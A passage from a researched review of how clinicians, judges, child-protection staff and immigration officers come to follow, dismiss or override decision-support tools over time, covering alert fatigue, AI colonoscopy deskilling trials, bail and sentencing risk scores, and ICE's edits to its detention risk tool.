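Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the reminder and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to 0.65, and one proper response then lowers it to 0.59. When a doctor's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next reminder were 64% to 81% higher, depending on the value of α. The model compared each doctor with themselves at other times, so this increase does not simply reflect some doctors dismissing everything from the start.

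Doctors also became faster, spending an average of 5.9 seconds on their first reminder and 2.4 seconds on their 60th. They dismissed 13% of all reminders in under a second, which is hardly long enough to read the message.

This evidence of habit is not conclusive. Habit strength is in effect a weighted average of what a doctor did recently, so the main result is that doctors who have been dismissing reminders tend to continue. Any other lasting reason for dismissing them would produce the same pattern. Each patient set off more than 30 reminders on average, and a doctor who had good reason to leave the catheter to a colleague would dismiss the message every time it returned. The analysis controlled for the doctor's rank and the number of earlier reminders, but not for whose job it was to decide. The speed of the dismissals is also ambiguous, because someone who has seen the same text 59 times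 does not need to read it again, and only doctors who often treated such patients reached a 60th reminder.

### Overload against desensitisation

People use "alert fatigue" for two processes. In overload, a person receives too many warnings, or too many useless ones, to pick out those that matter. In desensitisation, a person responds less and less to a particular warning over the months. Only desensitisation is strictly drift, since an overloaded doctor might respond badly from the first day. Overload calls for fewer useless warnings, while desensitisation might call for redesigning the warning periodically.

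Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the two explanations against each other in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used data from January 2010 to June 2013 on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

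The results supported one form of overload, which appeared to come from the number of reminders in a visit and their repetition rather than from how busy a clinician was over the year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The amount of work, measured by patients or by visits, made no difference. Clinicians whose patients had more illnesses also accepted fewer reminders, but this link narrowly missed statistical significance once the model included the other factors.

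To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues checked whether clinicians' acceptance of six reminders introduced during the study started high and then fell. Acceptance did not generally follow this pattern. Only a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because many of these patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

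Neither the overload result nor the desensitisation result is decisive. The overload result compares clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which is evidence against overload. The desensitisation result rests on only six reminders, and the typical clinician was already receiving over 4,000 a year. If clinicians had stopped paying attention to reminders before the study began, acceptance of a new one would not have started high and then fallen. The drug warnings could not show desensitisation either way, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

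Doctors do sometimes respond less to a new kind of message over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The Singapore and New York results are also compatible, because doctors can become quicker at dismissing a reminder without dismissing it more often. Ancker and colleagues also found persistence similar to what Wang found. When clinicians overrode the first reminder of a given kind for a patient, they overrode 88% of its later appearances, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Habit and a settled view of the patient would explain this equally well. The same ambiguity affects other repeated prompts, such as requests to approve a software agent's commands.

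### When dismissal is the right response

These logs don't show whether the overrides were correct, which someone has to check in the patients' files. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors compared the stated reasons with the patient's chart and published guidelines. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies and depended heavily on the type of warning.

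| Type of warning | Share that staff overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Override rates are a poor guide to whether doctors were right to dismiss warnings, as two studies of outpatient clinics show. In one, doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings to adjust a dose for poor kidney function, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 68.8% of drug-allergy warnings, and reviewers judged all of those overrides appropriate. Doctors therefore made about 550 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 kidney warnings and none for the allergy warnings, although the override rates differed by less than ten points. For a warning as poor as the allergy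 one, a rising override rate could mean that staff had sensibly learned to trust it less.

Each research team wrote its own criteria for these judgements, so some of the spread between studies may reflect stricter or more lenient reviewers, even though reviewers within a team usually agreed closely. A doctor may also type an acceptable reason without having thought about it. Nor does a rating of "appropriate" or "inappropriate" establish whether the patient was harmed, since most patients who receive a slightly wrong dose come to no obvious harm.

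The larger gap in the evidence on drift is that these studies do not measure early and late overrides against the same fixed standard. Topaz and colleagues compared override rates in different years but did not judge whether the overrides were right. The studies in Poly's review judged whether overrides were right but generally gave one result for the whole period.

### Colonoscopy without the tool

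Warning logs can't show how well people could still work without a system, because they only record what people do while it is running. A colonoscopy study is one of the few to measure this, though it concerns a system that uses machine learning instead of fixed rules. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can develop into cancer. AI detection tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

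Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial, then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations from roughly the three months before the tool's introduction with examinations from the three months after, on days when it was off. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

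The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

The main objection is that other things changed in the same months. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether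 doctors were rushing. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce when an unusually good period ends. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, also below the 28.4% from before they had the tool, although this difference could easily be chance. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the tool should have made up for much of the loss. A change in the patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. But relying on a tool that missed some adenomas could do the same, so the comparison is inconclusive.

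It is also unclear how much the drop would matter to patients. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the kind that most needs removing, at almost the same rate (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). These growths were rare in the sample, so the study could have missed a modest change. Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions, in a reply published alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

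### Later tests of the Polish result

Later research has not reproduced the fall. The closest attempt is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

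| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's rate after the tool's removal differed significantly from the rate before, and the less experienced doctors' apparent improvement nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination. But the trial does not rule out a smaller loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%.

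Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors have to look for polyps themselves again. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the tool much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

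A Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement, because its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) matched 4,712 patients at one centre from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in detection without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the tool arrived kept a high detection rate without it, and the others showed no significant change. But the experience doctors gained over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team also acknowledged that the patients examined without AI had more invasive cancers, which suggests that matching had not made the two groups fully alike.

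For beginners, the question is whether they acquire the skill at all. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. On the present evidence, such a loss is possible but unproven, and a few months' use does not inevitably cause it.

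### How lost skill would affect overrides

Bainbridge's worry about operators who only watch a machine applies here because overriding the tool well takes independent skill. The doctor has to notice an adenoma that the tool has not marked, and recognise when a mark is only a fold or a bubble. Suppose 100 patients each have one adenoma and the tool marks 90 of them. A doctor who can find 70% of adenomas unaided will catch about seven of the other ten. If that skill slips to 50%, the doctor will catch five, and misses rise from three to five even though the tool is as good as before. With the tool off, the same decline raises misses from 30 to 50. Real figures would probably be worse with the tool on, because the adenomas it misses are likely to be hard for people to find too.

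No override log would reveal this decline. When a doctor overlooks an adenoma that the system didn't mark, there is no recommendation to reject, so there is no override to count. The doctor's responses to marks could be logged, but a less skilled doctor might accept more false marks out of uncertainty or reject more true ones, so the override rate could fall or rise.

Knowledge may affect how readily people overrule a system. In the New York data, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may be because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology, though they may also be more inclined to follow guidelines. The data do not show which group was right more often.

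Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of unaided skill can be a reasonable trade. If a tool reliably spots adenomas, doctors may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing, faulty or misleading. Having a tool can improve detection. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, describe a study in which randomly selected US veterans' facilities received detection tools. Detection rose by four percentage points at the facilities that adopted them and fell slightly elsewhere, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study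 finds*. A hospital's overall figures could improve in this way while its doctors' unaided skill declined, so it would have to measure performance both with and without the tool.

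## Field studies of judges and child-protection staff

Hospital logs can show that doctors' responses to a warning changed, but the cause is hard to identify because patients, staff and warnings usually changed in the same months. Researchers who study courts and child-protection agencies have sometimes been able to estimate a tool's effect on decisions and track it over time, for example when a new law covered only some defendants, a fault showed staff the wrong score, or a scheduling quirk gave the score to one team but not another. The effect shrank in Kentucky, Virginia and one large western county, while agreement with the score grew in Allegheny County.

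### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually sets the terms on which the person may leave jail before trial. These often include cash bail, an amount the defendant must pay to be released. In June 2011 a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and recommended release without cash bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025) describes the routine in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A court employee interviewed the defendant, added up points for factors such as missed court dates and pending cases, and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard the risk level but not the points, and decided in a few minutes. Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a couple of words such as "flight risk"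 were enough.

The law called for a large change in practice. About 90% of the cases in Albright's data scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting release without cash bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the law would have had to set the cut-off for recommending such release at scores below 4 instead of below 14.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, followed about 1.03 million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016 for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants judges released without cash bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The increase was larger among defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk. By January 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

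The law had less effect on how many defendants were released. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before the law and 67% after it. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rate would have risen to 100%. The effects on the two measures probably differ because many defendants who receive cash bail pay it. Dropping the payment for these defendants changes the terms of their release without changing the number of people in jail.

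Other changes over the same years could also have affected the figures. The 2011 law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. If police adopted citations gradually, the people who still reached a judge would have faced more serious charges each year, which could account for some of the decline. Kentucky also stopped using the original checklist in June 2013. From 2013 to 2017, the state automatically released people arrested for certain misdemeanours if their scores were low, without involving a judge (Albright 2025). If a yearly total includes these releases, judges' own return to cash bail was steeper than the total suggests. If it leaves them out, part of the decline may only mean that the easiest cases no longer reached a judge. Stevenson's explanation, that judges slowly returned to their old habits, is the most natural one, but the size of the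 return is uncertain.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, but Albright proposes that adding a recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a judge releases a defendant and the police make another arrest, everyone can see the mistake, whereas if the defendant stays in jail on cash bail, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime, which is the selective labels problem again. A recommendation to release protects the judge from some of the blame because the legislature wrote it.

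In Albright's model, a judge sets cash bail when

P(detained) × D < P(misconduct) × B

Here P(detained) is the chance that a defendant with cash bail stays in jail, and D is the criticism the judge faces for detaining someone. P(misconduct) is the chance that a released defendant misses court or faces a new arrest, and B is the blame the judge receives if that happens. Suppose P(detained) is 0.5, D is 1 and B is 5. The judge then sets cash bail for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation halves B, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

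Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences affected by the change in arrests. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they served as the comparison group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to avoid cash bail, from a baseline of 31%. Albright also compared defendants with almost the same scores on either side of the cut-off. The gap in how often they avoided cash bail was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 points after it. The extra 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off whom judges spared cash bail.

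Some of that increase could have come from judges who first heard the risk levels when the law made their use compulsory. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and therefore puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for borderline defendants. Another check used people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 points, although their risk level gave the judge no new information.

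This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions by itself. The evidence that blame explains the effect is less direct. Nobody measured blame, and a judge might follow a recommendation out of respect for the legislature or to save thought. Albright supports the blame theory with examples. In New York City, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant given low bail later committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

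Fear of blame explains why Kentucky judges initially moved away from cash bail more easily than it explains why they later returned to it. If the recommendation protected them from blame as well in 2015 as in 2011, they had no new reason to change course. But they may have found that it protected them less than they expected. Over the years, a judge sees some released defendants commit crimes but never learns which jailed defendants would have been harmless. Albright cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. If such episodes have a lasting effect, they would only make judges harsher. Researchers could test this by checking whether Kentucky judges who had been through such an episode returned to cash bail sooner than colleagues who had not.

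### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia brought risk scores into sentencing, where judges weigh punishment as well as danger. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who would otherwise have gone to jail or prison. The state set the cut-off so that the lowest-risk quarter would be recommended for a lighter alternative, such as probation.

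Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score had a limited influence on sentencing. Defendants who just qualified for a recommended alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the defendants with a recommendation received the alternative. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. The overall incarceration rate for these offences did not change and there was no robust fall in reoffending, so judges had few visible benefits to encourage them to use the scores.

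Much of the disagreement between judges and the tool was about age. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only 4. These overrides reflect a principle much older than the tool, so they were not drift, and overriding the tool less often would not have been an improvement by the judges' own standards.

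The statewide trend also hides differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, which combined sentencing data with a survey, found that Virginia judges varied widely in their use of the scores and were quite divided in their attitudes. A statewide decline could mean that most judges used the scores slightly less or that a few stopped using them entirely. Distinguishing the two would require following individual judges, as Cha and colleagues did with doctors in Seoul.

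### Morning and afternoon teams

In December 2021, the western county's child-protection division began showing screening teams a score from 1 to 20 for each report, with a colour from green to red. Because of a technical limit in the case-management system, morning teams could see the score but afternoon teams could not, which accidentally created something close to an experiment. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 records, one for each child on each report, from October 2020 to September 2023.

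In each meeting, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to review up to four reports. For each report, they chose between taking no action, sending the family to an informal assessment and opening a formal investigation. Staff did this work only a few times a month, in teams whose membership kept changing. The model's score was based on the family's past records and, by design, did not take into account the report under review. Managers told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise to deliberate as before.

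The effects were modest. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the remaining ones to the informal track, with no clear change for high-risk reports. However, the pattern across risk levels depends on the method. In their most fully adjusted model, using the score lowered the screen-in rate for low- and medium-risk reports by about nine percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Another model, which compares reports by whether the score was available, regardless of whether anyone looked at it, instead suggests that teams screened in more high-risk reports, relative to those with the lowest scores, when the score was available.

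The tool's effects were concentrated in the early months and then weakened. Over the same period, staff consulted the score more often, although conversations with screeners had suggested otherwise. A manager who tracked only how often staff opened the dashboard would have concluded that staff were adopting the tool and missed its declining influence.

Haim and Vaithianathan offer three explanations without choosing between them. Staff may have internalised the scores well enough to anticipate them without seeing the number. They may have begun to disregard the scores while still looking at them. Or the scores may have become less accurate, for instance because the pandemic had delayed effects on who reported families. If staff have internalised the scores, the county may need to do nothing, but if the scores have become less accurate, the model needs retraining.

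The county's data could help separate the three explanations, because they include a score for every report, whether or not a team saw it. Staff signed up for teams according to their own schedules, so lessons from the morning could carry over to the afternoon. If staff had internalised the scores, afternoon decisions should have come to agree with them even though the afternoon teams couldn't see them. If staff had begun to disregard the scores, morning decisions should have moved back towards the afternoon pattern. If the model had lost accuracy, later scores should have predicted removals from home less well than early ones. When discussing their method, Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that screeners could have learned much from such sparse contact with the tool, a doubt that fits poorly with their first explanation.

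The study has a more serious weakness in its timestamps. Its stated method is a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the gap between morning and afternoon teams after launch and subtracts the gap before launch. That requires knowing which meetings before December 2021 took place in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating the sessions throughout the whole period. In their discussion of limitations, they write that this made a difference-in-differences design impossible, although that is the design they describe earlier.

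The study has no baseline from before launch, so nobody can tell whether morning teams had always been stricter. This matters because after launch they screened in 48% of records, compared with 37% for afternoon teams, although the average risk score was the same. That raw gap is in the opposite direction to the effect the study reports. Adjusting for supervisor, date and type of report helps but cannot replace the baseline. The fade is plausible and resembles the one in Kentucky, but this study is weak evidence for it.

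### Caseworkers who discounted the score from the start

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County that show how people disregard a score. The county introduced its tool through a randomised trial, in which only some teams could see the score, and recorded 52 meetings soon after launch. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed them, and then opened the score, so they usually had an answer before they saw it.

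When the score agreed with the decision staff had already reached, nobody questioned it. When it disagreed, staff looked for faults in the score instead of reconsidering their decision. They argued that it relied too heavily on history, gave too much weight to particular factors such as a parent's drinking, and missed the context. One team took no action on a report with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. In other cases, the reason was that the family was already in contact with a social worker. Staff found little to argue with in middling scores, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

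Some of these criticisms were sound, since this model also ignored the current report. Others were guesses by staff, who had received three hours of training. Some wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team decided to have someone look into the allegation instead of taking no action. The study's statistical analysis found no significant link between scores and decisions. But a team could take a score seriously and still reach a different conclusion, because the team was judging a new allegation and the score came from a model of the family's past. The recorded discussions are better evidence that staff disregarded the scores. Staff knew they were being recorded, which probably made them pay more attention to the score than usual, if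 it affected them at all.

The recordings date from the tool's early days, so they do not show drift, but they do show that staff can discount a score from the beginning, especially if they see it after making up their minds. Where a tool's effect faded elsewhere, staff may therefore simply have returned to an old routine that the new tool had briefly disrupted.

### Allegheny's errors, newcomers and defaults

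De-Arteaga and colleagues studied faulty scores at Allegheny, which offer a different kind of test because the errors were unrelated to the families' circumstances. Staff overrode the mistaken flags more often than flags in general, which suggests that they were drawing on other information. But they still investigated most of the mistakenly flagged cases, and the study cannot establish how many of those families needed a visit anyway because of what the caller had said. The study also covers only one period, early in the tool's use. To learn whether staff remain able to catch errors, the county would have to repeat the comparison after a later fault.

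Staff turnover may change how closely an office follows the score. In Allegheny, newer workers followed it more closely than those who had screened calls before it was introduced. Haim and Vaithianathan suspect that the same may be true in the western county, though they could not examine it. They add that experienced staff are not necessarily better at predicting risk. Newer workers' closer agreement with the score could therefore mean that they check it less well or that they use it better.

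Allegheny also attached default decisions to the scores, which the western county had not done. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 evaluation found that staff working under the revised defaults screened in far more high-risk cases than before the tool existed, though other policies had changed too. Haim and Vaithianathan recommend a similar protocol, under which teams would investigate every high-scoring report unless they gave a reason not to. They describe a dilemma for agencies, in which an optional tool may make no difference and an effective one may need the force of a rule. Once the tool has that force, rising agreement with the score could reflect either trust in it or compliance with policy.

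### Why staff move towards disregard

Staff might override a tool because they fear blame, because context is missing, or because enforcement is weak. Each cause would produce a different pattern of overrides, so the studies' findings can help test these explanations.

If blame were the main cause, staff would resist advice to be lenient more than advice to be strict, because a release that goes wrong is visible, unlike a needless detention. The Kentucky results and the two reversed decisions in Douglas County fit this prediction, and Eiermann and colleagues report that in the full trial, access to scores slightly increased investigations of high-risk reports without reducing those of low-risk ones. Virginia's judges fit the prediction less well because they kept being lenient with young defendants who had high scores, even though those decisions were the most likely to embarrass them later.

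Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter overall after the state introduced it in 2001. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism, much as the release recommendation did in Kentucky. Fear of blame can therefore lead officials to rely on a tool as well as to disregard it, depending on whether the tool helps them justify what they already want to do.

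Missing context explains the child-protection overrides better. Staff in both Douglas County and the western county had read allegations that the model did not use. But this gap was as wide on the first day as in the second year, so by itself it would lead staff to disregard the score at a steady rate. They could come to disregard it more over time if they discovered the gap gradually, case by case. Overrides should then increasingly concentrate on reports where the new allegation conflicts with the family's history, and those overrides should often be right, which would make the change a sensible adaptation. Missing context is a less likely cause in Kentucky, where the score included the current charge.

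Enforcement is the clearest difference between the places where influence faded and the one where it grew.

| Place | What ignoring the tool required | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | A few words on the phone | More than half of the initial rise gone by January 2016 |
| Virginia sentencing | No written reason if the sentence stayed within the usual range | Declined |
| Western county | Nothing | Appeared to fade |
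| Douglas County | Nothing | Weak from the start, with no later measurement |
| Allegheny County | A supervisor's written reason for overriding a high-risk default | Agreement rose, partly through policy |

Virginia judges had to justify any sentence outside the guidelines, and from 2009 their compliance counted in their evaluation for reappointment. But the risk score only widened the range of acceptable sentences. A judge who ignored a recommendation for probation and imposed the usual jail term was still complying, so these rules put no pressure on judges to use the score. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that without a meaningful penalty for deviating, risk assessment is unlikely to be an effective means of reform.

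Weak enforcement, however, only lets staff act on motives they already have, whether fear of blame, principle or habit. This matches Rasmussen's expectation that practice moves towards whatever takes less effort. The places compared also differ in many ways besides enforcement, and judges have far more independence than hotline workers. A better test would require written reasons in randomly chosen courts or offices and then follow their decisions for several years.

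Such a test would also need to examine more than overrides, because disagreement can take other forms when staff are under pressure to comply. Staff may alter the entries that produce a score, or an agency may change the tool until it recommends what its staff already do, as happened with US immigration officers.

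## Immigration detention records: a tool edited to match its users

Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits while the law's recommendation stayed in place. At US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people for immigration violations, staff often overrode the risk tool, and managers changed its recommendations partly so that staff would need to override it less.

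ICE can detain people while a court decides whether to deport them. Since early 2013 its officers nationwide have used the Risk Classification Assessment, software that recommends detention or release in roughly 350,000 to 450,000 cases a year. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the software's rules from documents they and their colleagues obtained by suing the government.

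### How the tool works

The officer first records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether the law requires detention and calculates two scores. The public safety score comes mainly from criminal records. In the first version, a recent conviction for drug possession added 2 points and one for intentional homicide added 7. A total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high. The flight score comes mostly from an interview. For example, having no stable address added 2 points, and having a spouse or child who was a US citizen subtracted 2.

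The tool could originally make four recommendations: release, detention with the option of release on bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which leaves the decision open. The officer records whether they agree and why. A supervisor then makes the final decision and must type a justification for overriding the tool. If the tool left the decision open, the supervisor doesn't have to justify the choice, because there is no recommendation to override.

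In January 2014 and February 2015, ICE changed the rules for combining the two risk levels. The recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain were as follows.

| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
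| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

The points for particular offences and the boundaries between low, medium and high also changed, so the same person could move to a different row.

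### The first year

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. The most common reason was expedited removal, a fast procedure for deporting recent arrivals without a hearing. The tool was recommending bond for these people although the law required detention, so supervisors were correcting an error. The second most common reason was a charge of driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with such a charge, and ICE had told staff that the tool did not replace local bond policy, so many early overrides continued an existing practice.

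Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They use "dissent" mainly for supervisors' overrides, but also for officers' objections. In the year after the November 2012 election, the dissent rate fell from 30% to a little over 15% under a single version of the tool, 2.3. Koulish and Calvo accept that staff may simply have been getting used to the tool.

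That is plausible, but two other changes in the same year may also have affected the figures. ICE extended the tool from two pilot offices to the whole country between November 2012 and January 2013, so the early and late figures may come from different offices. Sometime between February and August 2013, it also corrected the recommendation for expedited removal, the largest single source of overrides. Koulish and Calvo treat the scoring within version 2.3 as fixed. If the correction took effect without a new version number, it caused part of the fall they attribute to users.

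### Editing the tool to reduce overrides

A memo that ICE headquarters sent to field offices in January 2014 is the clearest evidence that managers adapted the tool to its users. It announced scoring changes meant to bring recommendations closer to the agency's priorities and to the decisions staff were already making. Headquarters expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The score for drug possession, except of marijuana, rose from 2 points to 4, and the maximum score for low risk to public safety fell from 4 to 3.

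Suppose 100 people each have strong ties to their community and one recent conviction for possessing cocaine. Under the first version, each scores 2 for public safety, and the tool recommends release. Supervisors override it 60 times to detain people. After the edit, the same people score 4, which now counts as medium risk, and the tool leaves the decision to the supervisor. Supervisors detain the same 60, but the records contain no overrides. If a later version recommends detention and supervisors seldom override it, they might detain 95 and release five.

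| | Tool recommends release | Tool leaves it to the supervisor | Tool recommends detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| People detained | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| People released | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Overrides | 60 | 0 | 5 |

The override rate falls from 60% to zero without anyone changing a decision. It then stays low while many more people are detained. An override rate can therefore fall because the tool was edited to match its users, because the tool improved, or because staff became less careful. A reviewer could detect such an edit by running the same old files through each version and checking whether the recommendations changed.

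Parts of the edit made the tool more lenient. ICE lowered the scores for petty theft and illegal re-entry and gave more weight to some family and community ties. The tool now recommended release for people with low public safety risk and medium flight risk. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that in New York the tool recommended release in 1% of cases in 2013 and 7% in 2014. These changes also fit the memo's aim of matching staff decisions, because supervisors had been releasing more people than the tool recommended. In early 2013, supervisors released 10% of people nationally, while the tool recommended release for 0.8% and left the decision to supervisors for another 20%.

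Over a longer period, though, judging the tool by how often officers override it would tend to favour detention. Hausman's later study of the tool, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), found that officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Changing recommendations from "release" to "detain" would therefore prevent many overrides and cause few. Managers who wanted only to lower the override rate could make the tool harsher without intending to.

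Koulish and Evans report that ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it. A better measure would have been whether people it rated low risk attended their hearings and committed no crimes. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the scoring and its changes, and received no documents containing any. They also found no sign that ICE had raised the score for drug possession because people it had released went on to commit crimes.

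### New priorities in 2015

ICE made the next large edit to the tool in February 2015, to match the enforcement priorities President Obama had announced in November 2014. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to the flight score, and a score of 9 was enough to be rated high risk. Most traffic offences stopped counting towards the public safety score. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

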